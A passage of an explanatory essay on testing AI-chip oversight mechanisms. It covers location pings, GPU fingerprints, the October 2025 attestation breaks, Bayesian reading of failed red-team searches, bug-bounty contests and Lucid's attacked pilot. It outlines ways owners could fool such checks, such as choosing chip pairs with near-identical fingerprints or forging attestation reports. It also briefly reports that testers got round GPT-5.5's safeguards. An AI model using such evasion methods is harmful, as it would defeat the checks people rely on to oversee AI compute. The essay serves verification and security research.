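If customers run this software on their working fleets, Nvidia could learn things a short demonstration would not reveal, such as how often a busy chip replies late or a firewall blocks the exchange. Google may already have similar experience. Two people who know its operations told Reuters that the company tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres for security.

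In both cases, though, the owner wants the answer to be right. A company worried about theft has no reason to deceive its own inventory system, and a smuggler can decline to install an optional program. Years of reliable service at Google would show that location checks can be deployed among willing owners. To learn whether the checks also withstand owners who want to cheat, someone would have to try to defeat them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot in which an independent team would do this.

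### From a few chips to the whole fleet

Some supporters think ping-based checks could spread quickly because the chips already contain the necessary hardware. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), flexHEG researcher James Petrie says that, based on his experience as a firmware engineer at Intel, the firmware update would not take Nvidia much work. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

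*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives much longer times for more secure hardware. If location checks needed new chips with better security, development would probably take at least two more years. A separate security device attached to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Installers would also have to find the chips first, which is difficult without the location data the device is meant to provide.

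These estimates are compatible because they concern different mechanisms. The cheap version relies on the key protection in existing chips, while the slower versions are meant to improve that protection. Nobody has built a mechanism that offers the security of a new chip for the price of a firmware update.

Other obstacles appear only with large numbers of chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points to the variety of AI chips in use and the lack of standard ways to take measurements from them. It also warns that someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters on current GPUs. An unsigned design document that builds on the IAPS study, and is also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, notes that most AI chips need the host's main processor to handle the exchange. Owners would also have to open their firewalls to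 the landmark servers. The document cites network studies that located computers to within about 100 km in Europe and the United States, but says that accuracy in the countries where chips can lawfully be sent still "requires empirical validation".

Fingerprinting would add work before each chip was sold. Suppose a regulator wanted to check every chip once a day for five years, using a new seed each time. Each chip would need 1,825 recorded seeds. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, as in Tee and Happel's test, the recording would take almost 12 hours per chip. That may be tolerable for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but the test used only two seeds on 24 chips, which was too few to reveal the problem.

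### What trials without a failure can prove

If a prototype works every time, a statistical rule can show how rare failures are likely to be. Suppose that a mechanism fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and that the trials are random and independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

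*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a prototype has no failures in 300 random trials, an engineer can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent.

The rule can help estimate how often a location check would wrongly flag an honest owner's chip. In a fleet of one million chips, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000 false alarms each time the regulator checked every chip. A trial of 3,000 randomly chosen chips in lawful locations, with no false alarms, would be enough to show that the rate was probably below 0.1 percent, so a moderately large pilot could provide good evidence on this one part of deployability. To reduce false alarms, the design document that builds on the IAPS study proposes flagging a chip only after a pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days.

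Even if chip owners are honest, the strength of the result depends on what counts as a trial. Tee and Happel's lower limit of 98.5 percent is about what 240 independent pairs of runs with no mistakes would give. But the runs came from only 24 chips, and repeated runs on one chip provide little evidence about the others. For estimating the share of chips with fingerprints too unstable to recognise, *n* is 24, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12.5 percent, or one chip in eight, despite the perfect score.

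The rule stops working when the trials are random but an attacker can choose which chips to use. If one pair of H200 chips in every 1,000 had fingerprints too alike for a landmark server to tell apart, a test of 24 chips, which form 276 possible pairs, would have about a 76 percent chance of including no such pair. A shell company with 10,000 chips would have nearly 50 million pairs, of which about 50,000 would be indistinguishable. It could search for one of these pairs, send one chip to China and keep the other in Malaysia, and the server would confuse the two every time.

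More random trials would measure the 1-in-1,000 rate more accurately, but that is not the rate that matters to the regulator. An attacker can also create conditions that would never arise by chance, such as running altered software on the chip. If honest owners never do this, even a million successful trials with them would not test it. The testers would have to look for the worst case themselves.

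## What a successful attack shows

In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the attestation in several makers' trusted execution environments. Many oversight proposals rely on the signed reports that attestation produces, and those reports may therefore be forgeries. Two of the makers, AMD and Intel, replied that they had not promised to protect against this attack, and their earlier documents confirm this.

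### What the makers had promised

AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it did not plan to provide a fix, because physical attacks are outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, its trusted execution environment for servers. The same day, Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, that the result did not change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type were out of scope.

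Any designer could say this after a successful attack, which is why Popper wanted the criteria for refutation set in advance. AMD and Intel had done so. In slides from 2021, AMD's Brijesh Singh listed "advanced physical attacks" among the things SEV-SNP does not protect against. Intel (2025) traced its own exclusion of such attacks to a paper it had published in 2021.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) conceded that the attacks need physical access but replied that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". (Secure enclave is another name for a trusted execution environment.) He describes enclaves as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, so that a cloud provider cannot see what its customers are computing. A cloud provider can open its own servers, and a customer who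 knew only this general promise would expect to be protected if the provider did so.

Part of the confusion comes from which physical attacks the makers claim to protect against. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that the makers cover passive attacks, which encrypted memory protects against, but exclude active tampering with the hardware. The October 2025 attacks disproved the looser claim in circulation, that whoever runs the machine cannot get at the data, but not the precise claim in the technical documents.

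The makers' choice of threat model also affects which failures appear in public records. AMD issued an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for a flaw that an attacker with administrator privileges could exploit through software, and it scheduled fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE entry for two physical attacks that researchers had published shortly before the October result. A regulator who judged chips only by their CVE entries would see the moderate software flaw but miss the physical attacks.

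### When the suspect owns the machine

Cloud customers can often accept that chipmakers exclude physical attacks, because they trust the owner of the machine, but a regulator may be checking that owner. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) therefore treats physical attacks as in scope for treaty verification and warns that a state might also have influence over the chipmakers.

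The maker claims that its hardware withstands certain attacks. This implies that the hardware is secure enough for a regulator only if those attacks include every one the regulator needs it to withstand. The regulator needs it to withstand the October attack, which the maker's claim doesn't cover. The attack's success therefore shows that the hardware isn't secure enough for the regulator, but it doesn't refute the maker's claim.

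| Claim | Who can touch the hardware | Effect of the October 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's: hostile software elsewhere on the machine cannot forge a report | Nobody hostile | None |
| A cloud customer's: reports from a reputable provider's machines are genuine | The provider, whom the customer trusts | None, if the provider guards its machines |
| A regulator's: an owner cannot forge a report about its own server | The suspect | Refutes it |
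| A regulator's: an owner cannot extract the secret key from a GPU | The suspect | Does not test it |

The last row matters for location checks. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia's system relies on protected virtual machines on the Intel or AMD processor that works alongside the GPU. This is a serious failure for any scheme in which a server reports what its GPUs are running. A ping-based check needs only the GPU to keep its own key secret and reply quickly, and the researchers got round GPU attestation without taking that key. The result gives a regulator reason to have the GPU's key protection attacked too, but it does not show whether that attack would succeed.

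Even if a maker's security claim held against the attacker a regulator worries about, it would not cover everything the regulator needs to know. Gloria Z points out that attestation covers one protected virtual machine, and the owner could run something else in a second one on the same hardware. An inspector with an unforgeable report would still have to find out what the rest of the machine was doing.

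### Four replies to a break

People who depend on a broken mechanism can repair it, narrow what they claim for it, add a safeguard or abandon it.

A *repair* restores the old claim for a new version of the product. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a flaw it had no obligation to repair, since the flaw requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, according to the company's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The flaw behind the October result is harder to repair. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces it to the way the processor encrypts memory, which only new hardware can change, and considers waiting for that hardware unrealistic as of 2026. An earlier Intel version for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because the stronger protection made it slower.

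Repairs also tend to block one attack at a time. Intel recommended a setting on its newer server processors that gives extra protection against one of the two attacks published shortly before October, but the October attack worked on those processors too. If a similar flaw turned up in the AI chips themselves, replacing them would be very expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

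One can *narrow the claim* to say that attestation is reliable if attackers cannot physically reach the machine. Intel in effect did this after the attacks when it told people who rely on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected. The narrower claim is probably true of a well-guarded data centre. But ordinary attestation identifies the program and the type of processor, not the building, so a verifier cannot tell whether the condition holds. An attacker could run the program on a machine at home and present its report as one from a reputable cloud provider.

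That is why a narrower claim usually comes with an added safeguard, in this case evidence of who has the machine. Rezabek and colleagues get this evidence from a second security chip, which many servers already contain and which the cloud company certifies as its own. The second chip and the main processor each record the software that started up, and a verifier compares the two records. If someone runs the program at home and uses the second chip's report from an uncompromised machine in the cloud, the records should disagree. In the stricter version of the design, the protected program also includes a fingerprint of the second chip's signing key in its report, so the two reports cannot come from different machines. The team built the system on Google Cloud and wrote a formal proof of its security. The proof assumes that the cloud company does not tamper with its own hardware.

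Sakurai's version doesn't need the second chip. Every processor has a unique number that appears in its attestation or in the maker's certificate, and the organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate containing the same number. A verifier checks that the two numbers match. A key stolen from a different machine fails this check, because the chipmaker's certificate links the key to the number of the processor it came from. In Sakurai's tests the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds that Rezabek and colleagues reported for getting a signature from the second chip. The check is fast, but its speed is no evidence of how well any organisation guards its machines.

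Versions of this safeguard are already in use. Google lets anyone look up whether a processor belongs to it. Flashbots, a research organisation in the cryptocurrency industry, has built this lookup into its software, so users of its software can tell whether a service is running in a Google data centre or "potentially someone's basement". *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft by Intel engineers, sets out a common format for such statements of ownership.

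The difficulty for AI oversight is that the data centre may belong to the suspect. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That is reasonable for Google renting machines to a bank. But a shell company set up to move chips to China has no reputation to lose, and a state may value a secret training run more than its data centre's reputation. The certificate would then correctly identify the suspect as the machine's owner, but that ownership is what makes the attestation unreliable. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. The certificate also names an organisation rather than a place, so if the organisation sells a server or ships it abroad, the certificate remains valid until the organisation withdraws it.

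The safeguard is more useful when a regulator trusts the owner of the chips and wants to check whoever rents them, such as an AI developer using a large cloud company. *Attestable Audit*, a 2026 proposal for checking a developer's private software, recommends that a neutral third party host the machine that performs the check, because a developer who hosted it could forge the results and a malicious host could steal the developer's secrets. An audit is fairly easy to move to a neutral machine, but a treaty might require checks on the cluster itself, and a cluster of 10,000 chips is not easy to move.

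The last reply is to *abandon the mechanism*, though oversight could continue using other devices. Baker and colleagues consider attaching separate devices to AI chips, such as sensors that record power use or taps that copy a sample of the data travelling between chips. Engineers could design these devices purely for security, and both sides of a treaty could inspect them. There is much less room to do this with a chip that has to run AI as fast as possible. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. A regulator who switched today would be relying on security claims that hardly anyone has tested.

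### From the laboratory to the data centre

Supporters of hardware-based oversight can object that critics apply a double standard when they dismiss a prototype because it worked only under particular conditions, since attacks also depend on particular conditions. Researchers may have needed rare skills, plenty of time and an unguarded machine to make an attack work. Their success does not prove that a smuggler could do the same thing cheaply, secretly and on thousands of chips.

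One such success still refutes a claim that the hardware withstands every attack, if the threat model includes those conditions. But a regulator might make the weaker claim that nobody can cheat on a large scale without being caught. For that claim, it matters how much the attack costs, whether it can be kept secret and how widely it can be used.

*Attestable Audit* and Rezabek and colleagues both put the price of the necessary equipment below $1,000, which a shell company could easily afford. A remote verifier cannot detect a forged report if its signature is valid, so someone would have to look for evidence of tampering in person, on the machine or in the building. Ansari thinks this is the right place to look when the adversary is a state. He compares the task to nuclear inspection, where the aim is to ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find later.

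The objection is strongest for attacks on many chips. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly open up and alter thousands of chips one by one in a specialised laboratory. He worries more about a state corrupting a chip's design or manufacture, since that would affect a whole production run. But his argument about scale applies only to attacks that are expensive to repeat. Suppose an owner has 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, and wants to forge reports for all 1,250 servers. If each server took a technician a day, at $1,000 a day (both figures are invented), the labour would cost $1.25 million. That is less than half a percent of the $300 million the owner would have spent on the GPUs at $30,000 each.

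Some kinds of cheating would need far fewer machines. Gloria Z estimates that 1 percent of a 10,000-GPU data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. At eight GPUs to a server, the owner would have to hide the work of only 13 servers. An attack too slow to help a large smuggling ring might therefore still allow an owner to break a treaty.

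In the laboratory, researchers usually own the machine they attack, work in private and have as long as they like. A suspect would have all these advantages in its own data centre, but an intruder in Google's data centre would have none of them.

### The Clipper chip

An early dispute of this kind concerned the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls, and two government agencies each held half of a key that would let the police listen in with legal authorisation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. This refuted the claim that nobody could use the encryption without giving the government access. It did not refute the claim that the encryption was strong, and anyone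 who exploited the flaw would have been relying on that strength.

The National Security Agency, which had developed the encryption method, replied that there were simpler ways to avoid wiretaps. This was a fair criticism of the attack's practical importance, but it also damaged the case for the programme, because use of the chip was voluntary and free encryption software was already spreading. Privacy campaigners and technology companies objected to the government holding the keys, and foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones that the US government could listen to. Fixing the flaw Blaze found would have answered none of these objections. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. Few people outside the government bought it, and by 1996 the programme was effectively dead.

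### Past breaks and new designs

An attack on one product cannot refute a claim about another. Critics of hardware-based oversight can still argue that the next secure chip will probably fail because so many others have. The strength of that argument depends on what the old and new designs have in common.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, describe the track record of hardware security features as "mixed at best". In one example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies.

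Counts of known breaks are hard to interpret. A high count may mean that a product is weak or that many people are examining it, and a low count is poor evidence that an AI chip is secure if few people have attacked it. Baker and colleagues report that chip companies seldom ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that Nvidia had no programme for paying outsiders who reported flaws.

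The study lists six obstacles to confidence in the security of AI chips. The first two are past or present problems, while the other four are inherent in the task. The right-hand column shows what each would mean for a new design.

| Obstacle | What Baker and colleagues report | Would a new design have the same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' protections, though some companies have improved | Only if it shares the old designs' weaknesses |
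| Poor security practices | Makers seldom use outside attackers or a separate part of the chip dedicated to security | Not if the maker changes its practices |
| Speed against security | Customers reward fast chips and early releases | Yes, if the same chip has to run AI |
| Untrusted suppliers | A rival state may control design or manufacture | Yes, unless both sides can inspect them |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network | Yes, when the owner is the suspect |
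| Permanent flaws | Makers can fix some firmware after manufacture, but usually not hardware | Yes, for flaws in the hardware |

The October attack shows why the shared cause of failures matters more than their number. According to Sakurai, it exploited the same property of memory encryption as one of the attacks published shortly before it. A new processor with that property would have the same weakness even if its designers had changed much else, while one without it would avoid that weakness but might have another.

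Gloria Z and the RAND study by Baker and colleagues draw different lessons from the record. Gloria Z calls the security problems "numerous and fixable" and expects years of attacks and repairs to build confidence, especially if chipmakers publish their designs. Baker and colleagues think mechanisms built into AI chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair unless there is a major effort, possibly including replacing millions of chips, though they say existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough. The disagreement is largely about incentives. Gloria Z hopes that demand for private AI services will pay for most of the necessary work, but admits that companies gain little by making their products withstand the most extreme adversaries. Governments would probably have to pay for that protection.

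The most encouraging case in the RAND study is the iPhone. Its owner physically holds the device and sometimes wants to defeat its restrictions, so it is a closer comparison for AI oversight than a server in a guarded cloud data center. In the early and middle 2010s, owners commonly removed Apple's restrictions. By 2024, the publicly known methods worked only on phones whose operating system had not been updated for several years. Apple needed many rounds of breaks and repairs to get that far, and a state may have methods that nobody has published. Still, the improvement is evidence that a chip's protection is not bound to fail once its owner can hold it.

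## What a failed attack shows

Failed attempts to break into up-to-date iPhones are better evidence of security than a prototype that nobody has attacked, though the next attempt might still succeed. This evidence is stronger the more likely the attackers were to find a flaw if there was one.

### How far a failed search lowers the odds

Suppose a regulator hires a red team to attack the Kuala Lumpur location check. A flaw here means any weakness that would let an attacker in the threat model get a chip past the check. Before the test, the regulator thinks a flaw is as likely as not. If there is one, the testers have a 60 percent chance of finding it. They find nothing. (The probabilities in this section are invented for illustration.)

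Suppose 50 of 100 checks like this one have a flaw, and testers find it in 30 cases and miss it in 20. They also find nothing in the 50 sound checks. That makes 70 checks in which they find nothing, and 20 of those, or about 29 percent, have a flaw. If the testers had only a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, they would miss 45 of the 50. They would then find nothing in 95 checks, and 45 of those, or about 47 percent, would have a flaw. Since the chance of a flaw was 50 percent before testing, the regulator learns a good deal when the first search finds nothing, but hardly anything when the second does.

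This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. If *p* is the probability of a flaw before the test and *d* is the chance that the testers would find it, then:

*P*(flaw, given that the testers found nothing) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

A failed search multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*. If a search with a 60 percent chance of finding an existing flaw fails, even odds drop to 0.4 to 1. If a second team with the same chance of success also fails, they drop to 0.16 to 1, a probability of about 14 percent. It would take about nine failed searches with a 10 percent chance of success to match one with a 60 percent chance. This multiplication works only if the searches are independent. A second team that repeats the first team's methods will probably miss the same flaws, so its failure adds little evidence.

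The result also depends on the regulator's initial estimate. A critic swayed by the poor record of earlier secure chips might start at 90 percent.

| Chance that testers would find a flaw | Probability of a flaw after they find nothing, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

A supporter and a critic can therefore see the same failed attack, reason correctly and still disagree about whether the check is secure.

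Some flaws are also harder to find than others. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of an easy flaw, a 25 percent chance of a hard one and a 50 percent chance of neither. The testers would find an easy flaw 90 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the probability of an easy flaw drops to about 3 percent, but the probability of a hard one rises to 30 percent. The regulator can worry much less about a shell company that could find only easy flaws. For a state that could find both kinds, there is still about a one-in-three chance that a flaw exists.

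In practice nobody knows *d*, the chance that a search finds a flaw that exists. Software engineers sometimes estimate it by planting known flaws in a copy of a program and counting how many the testers find. If they find six out of ten, the best estimate is 60 percent, but with so few flaws the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent. If the odds of a real flaw were even before the search, a failed search would leave the probability of one between about 11 and 42 percent. That range is too low if the planted flaws were easier to find than real ones.

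### The RP2350 challenge

A public contest has shown that a short period without a successful attack can be misleading. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, launched the RP2350, a microcontroller (a simple processor for controlling other devices) with new security features. It offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret stored in the chip within a month. Nobody did. Halfacree's *Raspberry Pi Doubles the RP2350 Security Bug Bounty Prize to $20,000* quotes the company's Chris Boross as saying, "No one has managed to break the security on our new chip yet." The company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

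By then it had four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip. A separate team hired by the company found another vulnerability. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company paid all four winners the full prize. The company also lowered its estimates of how well some of the chip's protections worked and how expensive one kind of attack would be.

The contestants attacked the same chip throughout, so its flaws were already there during the month when no one reported a successful attack. One winner, Marius Muench, described the work as a "multi-month project" with many dead ends, which suggests that a month was too short. The bigger prize may also have helped. The company extended the deadline and raised the prize at the same time, so the contest can't show which mattered more.

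Raspberry Pi then released a revised chip. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack that defeated it, which needed physical access and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. A $20,000 prize would not pay for such a laboratory, so an unclaimed prize of that size is little evidence that a chip can resist attackers who already have one.

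A second contest has gone better for the company. In July 2025 it offered another $20,000 for a practical attack on the encryption that protects the chip's software. After about three months, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) called the encryption "thus far unvanquished" and announced an extension. With still no winner after almost six months, the company removed one of the main defences from the version under attack, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), and later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. It does not appear to have announced a winner since.

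Removing a defence made failed attacks more informative. If nobody can break the weakened version, the full version, which has one more protection, should be at least as hard to break. The company also asked for partial results so that it would learn of near misses. But one reader commented under the announcement that the prize was far too low to attract people with the necessary skills. If so, the long absence of reports is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

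### Skill, access and money

The skills needed to test AI oversight tools may be harder to find than the time or money. Tom Milton runs Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield that builds tools for verifying how people use AI chips. He argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that testing such tools properly takes the kind of experience in cyberattack and defence that states have. This seems right for a treaty between rival powers, since a failed attack by a less skilled team would leave the hard-to-find flaws largely unexamined.

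Testers also need access to the design. Without it, they may spend most of their time working out how the mechanism works, and their failure may show only that they ran out of time. A shell company would not normally have the designers' documents, but a state might steal them. If testers fail even with the documents, that is stronger evidence that the mechanism would resist either attacker. In *Part II*, a report on the flexHEG proposal, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want the whole system to be open source, which would give every outside tester access to the design.

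Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, including red teams and contests between builders and attackers. It wanted testers to work closely with the designers. It also listed questions that an early prototype of ping-based location had left open, including whether the system could withstand attempts to extract its key. The whole location check depends on the assumption that attackers can't extract it.

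Longview wanted tests that would either find flaws or "credibly demonstrate the absence of vulnerabilities", including to people without technical training. No attack test can strictly demonstrate absence, but testers can report who searched, for how long, and with what equipment and access, so that others can estimate *d* themselves. A legislator who reads only that "experts failed to break it" doesn't have the information to make that estimate.

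### Results that nobody sees

The calculation so far applies only if the regulator hears about any flaw the testers find. Suppose instead that the designer commissioned the test and has only an even chance of publishing bad news. A search with a 60 percent chance of finding an existing flaw then has only a 30 percent chance of bringing it to the regulator's attention. If the regulator hears nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 50 percent to 41 percent, compared with 29 percent if the designer had promised to publish.

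Selective publication can make even a favourable report almost worthless. Say a designer hires five independent teams, each with a 60 percent chance of finding a flaw, and publishes one report from a team that found nothing. If there is a flaw, the chance that at least one team misses it is:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

The designer would therefore very probably have a clean report to publish whether or not there was a flaw, so publishing one lowers the probability of a flaw only to 48 percent. If all five teams had reported and found nothing, the probability would have fallen to about 1 percent.

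Independent researchers distort the record in the other direction, because a successful attack can earn them a conference talk or a prize, while months of failed work seldom earn them anything. The public record of attacks on trusted execution environments therefore leaves out most failed attempts, so critics can count the successes but cannot calculate the success rate.

Adversaries have the most reason to keep their attacks secret. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya points out that a state could secretly rehearse its attacks on a replica of the monitoring equipment, then use only the methods that had proved reliable. Years of operation without a detected breach might mean that the state had failed, had never tried, or had succeeded unnoticed. Public tests would still make an attack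 harder, because the state would need to find a flaw that the tests had missed.

Governments that do the testing face a related conflict of interest, because the people Milton considers most qualified often work for agencies that might prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it themselves. The public can learn less from a highly skilled team that may hide its successful attacks than from a weaker team that has to publish them.

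Designers can also influence a result by choosing the test. The same difficulty arises with AI models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert work to find a general way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI may well have been right, but the public had to rely on tests that the company itself had arranged.

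### Lucid's attacked pilot

Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification tools, has tried to design its testbed to avoid these problems. It is installing its equipment at a government-funded research institute that runs clusters of AI chips for domestic users. Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute directs the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing begins, and they have committed to publishing negative findings as well.

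The first version covers two servers with eight H100s each, sixteen in total. Lucid has chosen three families of claims to test.

| Family of claims | A question it could answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing happens | Has anyone moved the GPUs without permission? | An identity anchored in the server's hardware, which auditors compare with its physical location |
| How the owner uses it | Did the servers run only the declared jobs? | A signed list of jobs, compared with measurements of power and network traffic |
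| Which model is loaded | Is this the model that the owner declared? | Attestation from trusted execution environments on the processors and GPUs |

A separate device inside the cluster compares these kinds of evidence with the signed list of jobs. It issues a signed receipt linked to the previous ones, without keeping a copy of the full network traffic. The evidence overlaps by design, so an owner who forged an attestation report, as researchers did in October 2025, would still have to make the power and traffic measurements consistent with it.

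Lucid has also published targets. The system should estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent, and detect unauthorised moves of the GPUs and network traffic above the approved level. Lucid also has to fix every vulnerability rated high or critical that the tests uncover. The detection targets are the kind of criteria that Popper wanted people to set beforehand. If the red team moves a GPU and the system doesn't detect it, Lucid can't easily argue that it met its target.

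Lucid hopes to end a test cycle with what it calls an "attacked pilot", a complete system on working hardware that has run live workloads and faced independent attackers, with the results made public. This would be stronger evidence than an unattacked pilot, which is the highest level on the earlier scale from paper design to live workloads. Because the institute runs the cluster, its testers can also act as a suspect who owns the machines. The red team's targets include physical tampering, which the makers of trusted execution environments largely exclude from their security guarantees.

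The project is due to last 18 months, far longer than the first RP2350 contest. How much a failed attack would show still depends on the skill of the institute's team, and Lucid says only that the team will include world-class security experts. Once Lucid fixes a flaw, the system will differ slightly from the one the red team attacked, and a fix can introduce new flaws. Lucid has not said whether the red team will attack the repaired version. Without a second attack, the public would be in much the same position as with GPT-5.5.

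Lucid acknowledges the system's limits. Nobody knows how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and the hardest part would be making sure that so many added devices are correctly installed. The testbed cannot detect computing on machines that the owner never declared. It can measure and limit information leaks through indirect signals, such as power use, but cannot eliminate them. Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Some attacks, such as searching thousands of chips for two with nearly identical fingerprints, become possible only in a large fleet, and failed attacks on sixteen GPUs would provide no evidence about those.

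Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written around the end of July 2026, describes the testbed as already operating. Neither Lucid nor its host appears to have published any results by early December, so the testbed does not yet provide evidence about security. It does show that a builder can agree to these conditions, and other companies could copy them. Trade associations that call for testing of chip mechanisms could ask for the same separation of builder and attacker.

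### How little anyone has searched

Amodo's status report on verification technology covers methods based on recomputation, in which inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the outputs match the record. By Lucid's account, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms and much less on turning them into a deployable system. It grades the security of the servers that would rerun the work, the installation of network monitoring devices, and physical security all as not on track. Red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

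The lack of a known attack on a new verification tool is very weak evidence that the tool is secure, because so few people work on verification. Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide were working on it full-time, and that total spending on research and development for international agreements had been less than £15 million. Milton has a commercial interest in governments spending more and says so, but the figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. If the few people who have looked at a mechanism had a 1 percent chance of finding any flaw that existed, their failure to find one lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50 percent to 49.7 percent. The same reasoning applies to the key protection in AI chips, which the makers have seldom asked or paid outsiders to attack.

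Interest in verification is growing. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on it alongside a major computer security conference, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended. The call for contributions, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, asked how to evaluate verification mechanisms "under explicit adversarial threat models", and the organisers offered quick research grants. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, concludes that many of the approaches are not yet ready for use at scale. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey published in December, also judges that the tools are not ready to deploy, although its author disclaims any expertise.

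Milton wants the British government to take a larger part. AISI could begin by trying to disguise the training of a model as ordinary use, to see whether Amodo's pilot would detect it. Later it could host experiments in which several governments and companies attack the same tools together. Milton would base these on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods of monitoring nuclear explosions. When a joint attack fails, each government knows how hard its own experts tried, so it doesn't have to rely on a rival's account of the attack.

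### When AI systems look for the flaws

Even a thorough search can lose its value as methods improve. In early 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its latest Mythos model to the public because it might help cyberattackers. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes the company's report that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in each leading operating system and browser. Developers and outside researchers had missed those flaws even though these programs are among the most closely examined in the world.

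This matters for oversight mechanisms in two ways. First, it suggests that earlier searches of software were less thorough than people assumed. A regulator who had given a past search a 60 percent chance of finding a flaw if one existed, and now thinks 10 percent is more realistic, should raise the probability of a flaw from 29 percent to 47 percent, even though nobody has found anything new in that mechanism. Second, it changes who can exploit a flaw. A shell company that could never have hired a team of expert hackers may be able to use an AI system to do some of their work. A threat model that assumed an unskilled attacker therefore needs to be revised.

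Red teams can use the same systems, so a failed search for flaws today can be stronger evidence of security than one from before 2026. That evidence also goes out of date sooner, because next year's model may find flaws that this year's missed. A regulator could require a new search whenever a much stronger model appears. Each failed search would add some evidence, as long as the new model could find flaws that the old one could not.

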